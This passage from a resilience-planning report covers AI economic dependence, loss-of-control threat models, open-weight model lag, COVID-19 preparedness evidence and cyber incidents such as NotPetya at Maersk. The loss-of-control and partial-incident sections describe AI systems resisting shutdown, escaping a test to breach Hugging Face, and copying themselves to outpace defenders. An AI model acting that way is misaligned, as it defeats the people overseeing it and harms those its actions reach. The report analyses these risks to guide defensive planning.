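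Leicht repeats in Asterisk his concern that other countries can't redistribute AI profits that only the United States can tax. How serious this is depends on who keeps the money that firms save on wages. Suppose AI replaces workers who earned $10 billion a year in the middle power. If a foreign AI company can charge $9 billion for the same work, only $1 billion stays in the country, and even taxing all of it would replace just a tenth of the lost wages. If competition holds the price to $2 billion, local firms keep $8 billion as profit, and a 50% tax would replace 40% of the wages.

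Forethought gives reasons to hope for the second outcome. AI has to be combined with factories, physical labour, expert knowledge, supplier relationships and trusted brands to produce much value, and most of these are outside the United States. Companies that invent general-purpose technologies often keep only a small share of the gains, and competition between AI companies selling similar products would push prices down. Current prices provide some support for this. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, compared the costs of two models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. The open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

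This reply depends on countries keeping access to good AI, and Forethought's default forecast is much gloomier. Superintelligence would make the United States economically dominant, perhaps producing 99% of world GDP, unless other countries secure a share. The reply also applies more to countries than to people. The gains may go to a factory owner while an accountant loses her job, so the government still has to tax the owner and support the accountant. A low-income state that relies on call centres has few factories to tax, and the call centres' foreign customers may keep most of what they save.

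The middle power seems able to absorb most of the harm as long as AI stays cheap and the government is willing to tax those who gain from it. Leicht recommends something like Denmark's system, in which firms can dismiss workers easily but the state pays generous, temporary unemployment benefits and retrains people. He doubts that this would offset all of the harm.

Keeping foreign AI out could make the harm harder to reverse. If local firms have to use worse tools, they become less competitive and need more protection, so reopening the market becomes more painful every year. Leicht points out that Japan and South Korea could protect their industries and later reopen because they were growing faster than the rest of the world. A country with an ageing population and second-rate AI probably wouldn't have that advantage. But his remedy, buying frontier AI and accepting the dependence, leaves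 the country exposed if the supplier cuts it off, so it needs the fallbacks described earlier as well as retraining.

### Loss of control

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* takes its worst case from a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. An AI system's goals come from automated training rather than hand-written code. Training sets billions of numbers inside the model, and nobody can reliably tell from them what it will pursue in a new situation. Almost any ambitious goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and stop people from switching it off. A superintelligence might kill people to prevent them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

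If that is right, loss of control fails all four tests. The hardest problems would appear only in systems powerful enough to make the first mistake permanent, so people couldn't learn from it. The system would act faster than governments and would resist every attempt to undo what it had done.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. Leigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate for human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. These judgements of probability don't settle whether people could recover from a partial loss of control.

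Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the premise, and their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute calls superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. They expect change to be slow even if AI methods improve suddenly, because putting those methods to use takes much longer. The AI system AlphaZero became superhuman at board games after playing against itself for a few hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people. If AI generally gains power this slowly, people will see failures while they can still correct them.

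That argument explains why hospitals and ministries might hand over decisions slowly better than it explains why an escaped system would be slow. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. An AI system acting against its developer's wishes wouldn't have to wait either. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test and breached Hugging Face, nobody had decided to deploy them there. The incident shows that slow adoption gives limited protection, though it doesn't show that an AI system could take over a country.

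An actor with little influence can plan its budget without deciding who is right about superintelligence. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, only prevention helps against it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the remaining harms are accidents and attacks, and ordinary recovery capacity can deal with many of those. Neither view gives the actor a good reason to buy equipment for outlasting a hostile superintelligence.

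### Partial incidents and refuges

An AI system could also escape without being capable enough to win, but a modest ability to hinder recovery can turn an absorbable incident into one that keeps growing. Suppose the system copies itself onto other people's computers, and the number of copies grows by 40% a day before defenders find and delete 30% of them. Each day then ends with 1.4 × 0.7 = 0.98 times as many copies as the day before, so the outbreak slowly shrinks. If the system learns where defenders look and they can delete only 20%, the daily multiple rises to 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12, and the number of copies doubles about every six days.

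With local preparation, the hospital can disconnect its network and work on paper while cloud companies close the accounts the system uses and the middle power's cyber agency warns other operators. This works only while people still control enough computers, electricity and communications to organise a response, so the plan shouldn't depend on the same AI models that have escaped.

If such efforts failed, a few people might survive in remote places. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss refuges as protection against extinction, including permanently occupied, self-sufficient underground shelters. Refuges work best against dangers that people carry, such as viruses, because these may never reach an isolated group. Some researchers doubt that new refuges would add much, since isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some protection.

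Refuges are much less useful against an adversary that is trying to reach everyone than against a virus, because the adversary can anticipate where people will hide. If a virus has an independent 50% chance of reaching each of ten refuges, the chance that it reaches all ten is about 0.1%. A hostile AI that finds the construction records may find all ten at once, so the other nine add almost no safety. Building in secret would help, but workers, deliveries and heat leave traces that a capable system could find.

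A refuge might help if an AI system caused a disaster and then left the survivors alone, but not if it went on to ruin the environment they needed to live. Even a successful refuge would save only a few hundred people. That could matter enormously to a foundation concerned with humanity's long-term future, but it would do almost nothing for the rest of a country of eight million.

### The adaptation window

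The adaptation window is the time between a dangerous capability first appearing and its becoming widely available. Defenders can use it to patch software, train staff or change rules while few attackers have the capability. For most outsiders, the window ends when someone publishes an open-weight model that has the capability.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind in general ability in the first part of 2026. It also lists separate estimates for particular skills, including hacking.

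| Ability | Source | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| General | Raschka, December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Hacking | AISI, most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Hacking | AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The estimates use different tests and models, so the last two rows don't show that the window for hacking grew between July and October. AISI's own figures suggest that it shrank after 2025. AISI gives a range because GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks. It warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April. A window of three to seven months is reasonable for planning around general and hacking skills.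 None of these tests measured biology separately.

A shorter window changes how an actor should divide its effort. Suppose the middle power starts building a defence when a new attack method appears, and needs six months to finish. Once criminals have the method, each month without the defence costs $4 million. A $3 million permanent response team would cut the building time to three months.

| Window | Loss without the team | Loss with the team | Saving before the team's cost |
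|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 4 months | $8 million | $0 | $8 million |
| 1 month | $20 million | $8 million | $12 million |

With a seven-month window, the team isn't worth paying for. With four months it clearly is, because the country can no longer wait for a threat to appear before it starts preparing. With one month the team is worth even more, but $8 million of damage would remain. Each extra month before criminals get the method would then save this country another $4 million and help every other country in the same position. So as the window shrinks, spending should shift first to defences prepared in advance, and then partly to delaying the spread of the capability. One country can rarely achieve that delay alone, so spending on it makes sense mainly for countries that can act together.

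Kapoor and Narayanan instead argue that if restrictions on powerful models gain only a few months, resilience should be the urgent priority. Their argument is persuasive for software repairs, which a competent team can finish in weeks, though a few months' delay could be valuable there too. It is less persuasive for defences that take years to build, such as a public health service. A low-income state with too few nurses won't train enough of them in four months, so it has to start before the danger appears or rely on others to keep the capability from spreading.

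Society may have no time to adapt to a loss of control, because the first AI system that people can't stop could do its damage from inside a frontier developer's data centre, before anyone else has a copy.

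## What pandemic preparedness shows

COVID-19 tested how well countries could cope with a danger they could not stop at its source. The first known outbreak was in Wuhan, China, in late 2019, and no other government had any say in the response there. Other countries could influence only whether the virus reached them and how much damage it did. Several research teams have since compared how countries fared, which nobody can yet do for AI harms.

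### Whether prepared countries did better

The Global Health Security Index scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to deal with outbreaks. Its six categories are prevention, detection, response, health systems, compliance with international norms, and "risk environment", which includes how effective the government is and how much the public trusts it. The United States ranked first in 2019 and then fared very badly in the COVID-19 pandemic, which led many people to decide that such scores were worthless.

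*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) tested this in 177 countries, using data from January 2020 to September 2021. The study took the infection rate and the share of infected people who died, and adjusted both for things governments can't quickly change, such as income, altitude and the age of the population. It then compared the adjusted rates with 12 measures of preparedness, including the index. None of the measures had a meaningful link with either rate.

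Trust was a better predictor of infections. Countries where more people said that most others can be trusted had fewer infections, as did countries with more trust in government. If these links are causal, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust in other people would have cut infections worldwide by about 40%, and doing the same for trust in government would have cut them by 13%. But low trust in other people is closely associated with inequality and corruption, and any of the three could be responsible. About 60% of the variation in infections remained unexplained.

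A year later, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, found that preparation did help. They compared each country's excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the normal level, with the number it would have had at American death rates for each age group:

mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (US COVID-19 death rate at each age × people of that age)

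Suppose COVID-19 killed 1% of Americans over 65 and 0.1% of younger Americans. At those rates, a country with one million people over 65 and nine million younger people would have 10,000 + 9,000 = 19,000 deaths. If it actually had 9,500, its ratio of actual to expected deaths would be 0.5.

Before this adjustment, countries with higher index scores had slightly more excess deaths (a correlation of 0.11), but after it they had clearly fewer (−0.39). Rich countries tend to score well and also have many old people, who were much more likely to die. After a further adjustment for income, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, or about 4,000 fewer deaths in the example.

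Both studies adjusted for age and for uncounted deaths, and both took their estimates of deaths from the same institute, so these adjustments don't show that the second study corrected mistakes in the first. The studies differed in what they measured and in how much they adjusted for. In the first, Bollyky and colleagues measured infections separately from deaths among the infected, and they also adjusted for obesity, smoking and air pollution. The Lancet team's Dieleman, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *Assessments of the performance of pandemic preparedness measures*, objected that such comparisons must properly account for national income.

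The positive result also depends on which estimates of excess deaths are used. When Ledesma and colleagues used those from the World Health Organization (WHO) or The Economist, the link with the overall score disappeared. They suspect that those estimates rely too much on reported deaths, which poorly prepared countries undercount. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) did find better records in better-prepared countries. But the institute's own figures for countries with poor records are partly guesses, so they could be wrong too. Three of the 2023 study's eight authors worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index.

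In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that, among 59 countries, those with higher preparedness scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The link weakened when they analysed rich countries and emerging economies separately. The score may mostly reflect which countries are rich and well run, although splitting 59 countries into two groups also makes a real effect harder to detect.

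Earlier work may have missed part of the effect by grouping islands with other places. Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, analysed 47 islands and 142 other places separately. On islands, deaths were low and did not vary with the score. Elsewhere, after allowing for income and corruption, a place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if its score were ten points higher.

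The studies agree more than their headlines suggest. "Risk environment" was the only category in the 2023 study that predicted fewer deaths whichever estimates the researchers used, and it includes public confidence in government, which is close to what Bollyky and colleagues found. So laboratories and plans probably help, but how much depends on whether officials can use them and people will cooperate. A middle power can't raise trust to Danish levels with one year's budget, but it can avoid losing the trust it has, for example by admitting early what it doesn't know.

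### New Zealand and Taiwan

New Zealand closed its border to almost all foreigners in March 2020 and went into a strict national lockdown a few days later. It aimed to eliminate the virus, which meant getting local cases down to zero and keeping them there. By June it had no known cases, and people went back to offices, schools and rugby matches. Returning citizens had to spend 14 days in a guarded hotel. When the virus spread beyond the hotels, officials traced contacts and locked down again.

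Taiwan had no COVID-19 lockdown in 2020. It had suffered badly from SARS, a related disease, in 2003, and had since built a command centre for epidemics. Officials began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, before most governments had heard of the outbreak. New arrivals mostly quarantined at home, and the authorities used their phones to check that they stayed there. Taiwan, with over 23 million people, recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020.

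Both places had fewer deaths in 2020 and 2021 than past trends would predict, partly because the same measures stopped influenza. High-income countries averaged about 90 excess deaths per 100,000 people, according to *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries*. At that rate New Zealand, with 5.1 million people, would have had about 4,600 excess deaths.

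New Zealand and Taiwan did more than postpone deaths. New Zealand let the virus spread in 2022, and COVID-19 has now caused or contributed to an estimated 5,500 deaths there. But according to *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025), New Zealand's running total of deaths from all causes stayed below the expected level until April 2023, and Taiwan's until June 2022.

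Boyd and colleagues count five places that explicitly chose elimination: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. Their age-adjusted death rates averaged 2 per 100,000 people below what was expected, while those of the other 188 places averaged 167 above. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of elimination because the 188 include the world's poorest countries. The average for high-income places was only 28 above.

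Being an island clearly helped. Among countries that closed their borders completely, longer closures were associated with much lower mortality on islands, but there was no significant link elsewhere. Even on islands the effect faded when the researchers controlled for corruption, though they could do this for only 19 of them. A sea border isn't enough by itself. *Lessons learned and lessons missed* found that deaths in England and Wales were 15–20% above normal in the year before mass vaccination. Nor is a sea border strictly necessary, since landlocked Mongolia also had fewer deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021. But Mongolia has only two neighbours, and very few people live near either border. A middle power in Switzerland's position, with over 300,000 people commuting in from surrounding countries, would find it much harder to keep the virus out.

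The cost of elimination is difficult to estimate. Boyd and colleagues found no consistent link between border closures and economic growth across all countries. Among the richest third, though, growth was about two percentage points lower where closures lasted longest than where they were short. RNZ (2024) reported from the first phase of the official inquiry that New Zealand's economy recovered faster than many others. The government's NZ$60 billion response fund, nearly NZ$12,000 for each resident, isn't a measure of what elimination cost, because countries that let the virus spread also paid people to stay at home. Around half of the fund's 821 programmes also had nothing to do with the pandemic, according to a government statement in Scoop's *COVID-19 Inquiry Released*. In the same statement, the government warned that the debt leaves less money for the next shock.

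Some of the response's harms don't appear in the accounts. Thousands of New Zealanders abroad couldn't get a place in a quarantine hotel, and Auckland spent over three months in lockdown in late 2021. In *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026), the NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned concluded that the country did well overall but adapted too slowly to later variants, and that some people lost all faith in government. According to Science Media Centre's *Covid inquiry phase two*, the commission also recommended that a future government present elimination as temporary from the start.

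### What the extra time was for

Closing a border delays a disease, and the delay saves lives in the long run only if the country uses it. New Zealand used most of its time well. It had no vaccine of its own, but it kept the virus rare until it could import one, and about 90% of people aged 12 and over had received two doses by mid-December 2021. The more contagious Omicron variant spread widely a few weeks later.

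Hong Kong also had the chance to vaccinate people before the virus spread widely. It recorded only about 200 COVID-19 deaths in the first two years and had plenty of vaccine throughout 2021. But many older people saw little reason to get vaccinated while there was no virus around, and some feared side effects. When Omicron arrived at the start of 2022, only about half of people aged 60 and over had received two doses. About 9,000 people died in five months, in a city of 7.4 million.

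Taiwan had a milder version of the same problem. When an outbreak began in May 2021, only about 1% of its people had received a vaccine, because orders had arrived late and few people had felt any urgency. Over 800 died before officials brought the outbreak under control.

Hong Kong's success against COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021 made the danger seem remote, which took away the pressure to prepare. A government that delays a harm should therefore set deadlines for the preparations it will make in the meantime, and probably announce them. PHCC, a public health centre in New Zealand, argues that the country should keep the ability to close its border and eliminate a virus, but reserve it for the most severe pandemics.

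### South Korea after MERS

In May 2015 a man came home to South Korea from the Middle East with Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease that has killed about a third of known patients. He visited several hospitals before doctors diagnosed him. The virus spread through crowded wards and emergency rooms, infecting 186 people and killing 38. The government at first refused to name the hospitals, which infuriated the public and left visitors unable to avoid them.

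Over the next few years the country fixed the specific things that had gone wrong. A new law required officials to tell the public where patients had been. Another gave investigators access to patients' phone locations and card payments during an outbreak. The regulator gained emergency power to approve new tests within days, when normal approval could take a year. The disease control agency hired more investigators and opened a round-the-clock operations centre, and large hospitals built more isolation rooms. In December 2019, a month before COVID-19 reached the country, officials held an exercise in which a family returned from China with an unknown form of pneumonia.

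| Date in 2020 | What happened in South Korea |
|---|---|
| 20 January | Doctors confirm the first case |
| 27 January | Officials ask more than 20 companies to develop tests and promise quick approval |
| 4 February | The regulator approves the first company's test |
| 18 February | A member of a large church in Daegu tests positive, and officials find thousands of linked cases |
| 29 February | New cases peak at 909 in a day |
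| Mid-March | New cases fall to about 100 a day, after tests on over 280,000 people |

South Korea and the United States confirmed their first COVID-19 cases at almost the same time. The American disease control agency sent out a faulty test, and regulators didn't let most other laboratories use their own until 29 February. Companies in both countries could make tests, but South Korea had already settled who could approve one and how fast.

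South Korea never had a national lockdown, yet *Lessons learned and lessons missed* found no detectable change in its death rate in the year before mass vaccination. Its reforms don't fully explain this. South Koreans were used to wearing masks, the country has many hospital beds, and its only land border was already closed, which made it almost an island. The contact tracing also harmed people, because officials published patients' movements in enough detail for strangers to identify some of them. After a May 2020 outbreak in Seoul nightclubs, including several gay clubs, the city had to offer anonymous tests because people were afraid to come forward.

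Most of these reforms cost much less than a new hospital. The low-income state would struggle to build isolation rooms, but it could pass an emergency approval law and accept tests that a trusted foreign regulator has already checked. The regional hospital could write down who may suspend normal purchasing rules in a crisis, and rehearse the procedure once a year.

### Why reserves decay

South Korea was ready partly because its last failure had come less than five years earlier. Elsewhere, preparations had lapsed. France held more than a billion protective masks around 2010, after preparing for a flu pandemic that turned out to be mild. Critics called the purchases wasteful, old masks expired, and successive governments didn't replace most of them. By early 2020 the state had 117 million surgical masks and no reserve of the higher-grade masks that best protect hospital staff. The United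 States gave out tens of millions of masks from its national stockpile in 2009 and never fully replaced them.

Each of those decisions probably looked reasonable at the time. The savings were visible immediately, but nobody could see the harm from a smaller reserve until the next pandemic. Even after COVID-19, donors pledged only $2 billion of the $10.5 billion proposed for the international Pandemic Fund, according to T20 Brasil, a network of research institutes that advises the G20.

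One remedy is to rotate the reserve through ordinary use. Suppose the middle power stores 50 million masks that last five years, so it must replace 10 million a year. If its hospitals use 10 million a year anyway, it can send them the oldest masks and restock with new ones. After the first purchase, the reserve adds little cost beyond the warehouse. If the hospitals use only 2 million a year, 8 million expire each year, which makes the reserve a likely target for budget cuts.

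Skills and contacts also fade as trained officials retire or change jobs. Exercises can keep them fresh, but daily work doesn't renew an emergency plan the way it renews a hospital's stock of masks, which staff use and replace. A foundation that pays for a reserve or a plan should therefore ask who will pay for its upkeep in year six. A smaller reserve with secure funding may be a better purchase than a larger one without it.

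### Vaccines and export bans

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the first thoroughly tested vaccine that December. A few successful teams supplied the invention for everyone, as with other best-shot goods. But each dose could go to only one person, and the countries with the factories decided who got them first.

COVAX, an international scheme to buy vaccines and share them fairly, planned to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. It didn't deliver its billionth until January 2022. The wider programme that included COVAX aimed to vaccinate 20% of the world by the end of 2021 and 70% by autumn 2022, but never got the money to meet those targets, T20 Brasil reports. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a single dose.

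COVAX raised much of its money later than rich countries, so it was behind them in the queue for vaccines. It also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. In March 2021, as a huge wave of infections began in India, the government held back exports to vaccinate its own people, and the institute didn't resume deliveries to COVAX until November. Other vaccine-producing countries also favored their own populations, though less openly. US contracts put American orders first, and the European Union required companies to get export permission. In March 2021 Italy used that rule to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia, a friendly country with a signed contract.

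India stopped vaccine deliveries to countries it had no quarrel with, at a time when its own hospitals were running out of oxygen. A country that depends on an ally's product should expect that both will need it most at the same time. The suspension of American AI models in June 2026 had a different cause, but it affected allies in much the same way.

Countries without vaccine factories still had some choices. Canada had no domestic production, so it signed early contracts with many companies for several times the doses it needed. This was expensive and pushed poorer buyers further back in the queue. Chile also spread its orders, and offered to host clinical trials for the Chinese company Sinovac. By July 2021 it had given two doses to more than half its people. Chile's approach is a promising model for the middle power, because its good hospital system and willing volunteers were useful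 to a manufacturer that needed data.

The African Union's members jointly ordered 220 million vaccine doses from Johnson & Johnson, partly because a South African factory was going to bottle them. In mid-2021, while most South Africans were still waiting for a dose, the factory shipped millions of doses to Europe under the company's contracts. Having the factory on the continent wasn't enough without a right to what it made. Brazil has since proposed a coalition to build vaccine factories in several regions. Gavi's *Pandemic threat isn’t just the virus* suggests that governments could make sharing the technology a condition of public research money. Any country that helps pay for a regional factory, or a regional data centre, should settle in advance who gets the output in an emergency.

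### What the Pandemic Agreement has changed

WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. As of late 2026 it does not yet bind any country, though WHO describes it as legally binding. Countries can't sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from them, and it takes effect only after 60 have ratified it.

The annex is meant to settle the terms of an exchange. A country that finds a dangerous new virus would quickly share samples and genetic data, which companies need to design vaccines. In return, participating companies would offer WHO about 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they make during a pandemic, at least half of that for free. Manufacturers produced roughly 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021, so a 20% share would have been about 2.2 billion, slightly more than COVAX's target.

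Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026. In September they were still discussing what a country must do when it detects a pathogen, which laboratories and databases would take part, and even what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). That month one of the agreement's architects warned against further delay (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). After two more weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes said there had been considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The new target is the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

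Even a finished annex might not stop a government from seizing doses at factories in its territory, because the agreement gives WHO no power to overrule national laws. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left WHO in January 2026. Since September 2025, amended international health rules have let WHO declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert than it could declare before, but low-income states have no firmer claim to vaccines than they had in 2020.

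COVID-19 killed millions of people, and nearly seven years after it began, governments are still arguing over definitions. That is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes a disaster will produce a strong AI treaty. Governments may move faster on AI if they fear for their own survival, but a country shouldn't budget on that assumption.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

The most successful strategy against COVID-19, keeping the virus out at the border, has no good equivalent for AI. No country can inspect everything that reaches it over the internet the way New Zealand could inspect every plane, and distance doesn't slow down an AI-assisted cyberattack. Countries with busy land borders are therefore a better guide for AI than New Zealand is, and those are the countries where preparation seems to have reduced deaths.

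The months before open-weight models catch up with the frontier are a closer parallel to this extra time. Hong Kong wasted a much longer delay, even though it already had vaccines in stock. A ministry could make the same mistake if it waits for an AI-assisted attack to frighten people into installing software fixes.

A virus also doesn't plan. Omicron spread past defences that had stopped earlier variants, but only because chance mutations had made it more transmissible. Human attackers with AI can look for the least protected hospital and change their method within hours, and an AI system beyond human control might do so too. Measures that worked for a year against COVID-19 could fail much sooner against either. Settling legal powers in advance, as South Korea did, becomes more valuable when responders have hours instead of weeks.

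A software patch is easier to share than a vaccine because copies don't run out. Access to the best AI models is scarcer, so it may be distributed as unequally as vaccines were.

The comparison is closest for an AI-assisted biological attack, since the weapon would be a virus. South Korea's tests and New Zealand's quarantine hotels would be as useful as they were in 2020. But COVID-19 began in one city, so other countries had a few weeks of warning. An attacker could release a virus in several airports at once, and it might be inside New Zealand before anyone considered closing the border.

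## What cyber incidents show

Unlike victims of COVID-19, victims of a cyberattack face people who plan. They have about as much control over the source of the harm as a small country has over a frontier developer. A shipping company can't arrest hackers in Russia, and a health service can't rewrite Windows. Each can only make its own network harder to break into and quicker to rebuild. Both kinds of work count as absorption, but they compete for the same budget. Basic protection here means measures that keep intruders out or stop them from spreading, such as software updates and two-step login.

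### Maersk, 2017

In the spring of 2017, hackers working for Russian military intelligence took over the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that most firms in Ukraine used. On 27 June they used it to spread NotPetya, software that permanently scrambled the data on every computer it reached. NotPetya entered the Danish shipping company Maersk through a computer in Odessa that ran M.E.Doc, according to Port Economics Management's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk*. Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* reports that it crippled the company's network within seven minutes. Staff took bookings by phone and moved cargo by hand, and Maersk's chairman later said that they kept up about 80% of the usual volume.

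Maersk had backups of almost all its servers, three to seven days old. But nobody could find a backup of the domain controllers, the servers that control who may use which systems, according to *Sobering account of the NotPetya cyberattack* (2018). The company had about 150 of them, which copied their data to one another, so losing a few would have done no harm. NotPetya wiped nearly all of them at once. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline. The office's internet connection was too slow to send the data to Britain, and none of the staff had a British visa. Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) describes how an employee flew to Nigeria with the hard drive and gave it to a colleague, who flew on to London.

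Maersk took nine days to restore the access system. FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market* quotes the company's annual report, which put the loss at $250–300 million. If the loss was spread evenly over two weeks, each day of delay cost about $20 million. An offline copy of one domain controller would have fitted on a hard drive costing a few hundred dollars, so the first few thousand dollars would have done the most good if spent on recovery.

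The next few million would probably have done more if spent on basic protection. WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018) recounts that Maersk's IT managers had asked in 2016 to divide the network into sections, so that an intruder in one couldn't easily reach the others. The company approved the money, but the senior managers, whose bonuses didn't depend on the project, never carried it out. Installing updates would have helped less, because NotPetya also stole passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to enter fully updated ones.

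### Ireland, 2021

On 18 March 2021, someone at Ireland's public health service, the HSE, opened a spreadsheet attached to a fraudulent email. The criminal group Conti spent eight weeks exploring the network, then encrypted much of it on 14 May. The HSE switched off its remaining systems to stop the damage from spreading, and hospitals across the country cancelled appointments and went back to paper records.

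Six days later the criminals handed over the decryption key for free, although they still threatened to publish patients' records. Even with the key, the HSE took until 21 September to decrypt all its servers. The consultancy PwC, which reviewed the attack for the HSE, found that the service had copied its backups to offline tape only periodically. PwC couldn't tell how much data would have been lost for good without the key. The HSE put its direct costs at about €80 million by October 2022.

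Basic protection would probably have done more than recovery here, and cheaply. Antivirus software on the first infected computer detected the attackers' tools on 31 March, but the HSE had set it to report threats without blocking them, and nobody acted on the report. The same group got into the network of Ireland's Department of Health, where security tools caught the ransomware and stopped it. The comparison is imperfect because the department is much smaller and investigators were already looking at its network. Still, five extra security analysts at €100,000 each would have cost €500,000 a year, a small fraction of the €80 million.

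### Costa Rica, 2022

Conti broke into Costa Rica's finance ministry in April 2022 and demanded $10 million. The government refused to pay and shut down its online tax and customs systems, so importers had to fill in paper forms while containers piled up. The attacks reached about 30 public bodies. Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he became president.

On 31 May, criminals using different ransomware, Hive, attacked the social security fund that runs the public hospitals. Staff unplugged their computers, worked on paper and cancelled tens of thousands of appointments. The tax and customs systems came back in June, about two months after the first attack. Spain, the United States and Microsoft helped with the response, and the United States later gave $25 million to strengthen the country's defences.

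Business groups estimated that the customs shutdown cost traders at least $38 million a day. They had an interest in a high figure, but even at a tenth of that rate, a week of disruption would have cost more than the American grant. In April the finance ministry most needed working copies of its systems. The hospitals had six weeks' notice that criminals were attacking the state, so in those weeks they should probably have spent first on basic protection, such as closing unused remote logins.

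| | Maersk | Ireland's HSE | Costa Rica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the damage | 27 June 2017 | 14 May 2021 | Mid-April 2022 |
| Time to restore | 9 days for the access system | About 4 months for all servers | About 2 months for tax and customs |
| Cost | $250–300 million | About €80 million in direct costs | $38 million a day for traders, by business groups' estimates |
| What made recovery possible | One server that a power cut had saved | A key from the criminals | Paper forms and foreign help |

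Two of the three victims recovered as fast as they did partly through luck, which is a strong argument for spending a little on offline backups and rehearsing recovery. But famous disasters make recovery look more important than it is, because few people hear about the cases where basic protection worked, as it did at the Department of Health.

### How much protection is worth buying

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb proposed the best-known rule for this in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). Let v be the chance of a successful attack if an organisation spends nothing more on protection, L the loss from a successful attack, and S(z) the chance of success once the organisation has spent z. The net benefit of spending z is:

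(v − S(z)) × L − z

An organisation should keep spending until the last dollar cuts its expected loss by one dollar. Gordon and Loeb calculated this amount for two broad families of S(z), the risk that remains after spending z, in which each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. In both families, the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of vL, the expected loss without the spending.

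The regional hospital's expected loss was $20 million. Suppose $5 million of protection would cut that to a half, $10 million to a third, and so on.

| Spending on protection | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| $2.5 million | $13.3 million | $15.8 million |
| $5 million | $10 million | $15 million |
| $10 million | $6.7 million | $16.7 million |

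The hospital does best by spending $5 million on protection, or 25% of the expected loss. The 37% limit would be about $7.4 million, so it would be a poor target for this hospital. Recovery measures also lower the limit. If offline copies halve the damage from any break-in, the expected loss vL falls to $10 million, and the hospital can justify spending at most $3.7 million on protection.

The improvements that PwC recommended for Ireland's HSE would cost an estimated €657 million over seven years, or about €94 million a year. As spending on protection alone, that would be within the rule's limit only if the HSE expected to lose more than €250 million a year to attacks. The programme might still be worthwhile, because it also replaces old computers and because the €80 million in direct costs leaves out harm to patients.

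The 37% limit depends heavily on the shape of S(z). In 2006 the computer scientist Jan Willemson constructed a case that meets Gordon and Loeb's general conditions but where the best amount to spend is half of the expected loss. He also showed that under slightly looser conditions it can be almost all of the expected loss. Spending this much can make sense when a defence does little until it is nearly complete. Gordon and Loeb also assumed that an organisation cares only about its own average loss. A hospital that would close after a bad attack, or whose network connects to 19 clinics, has good reason to spend more than the 37% limit.

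### Basic standards and tested backups

Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, requires five kinds of control: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on user accounts and protection against malicious software. Certification costs a small firm a few hundred pounds. The government says organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims.

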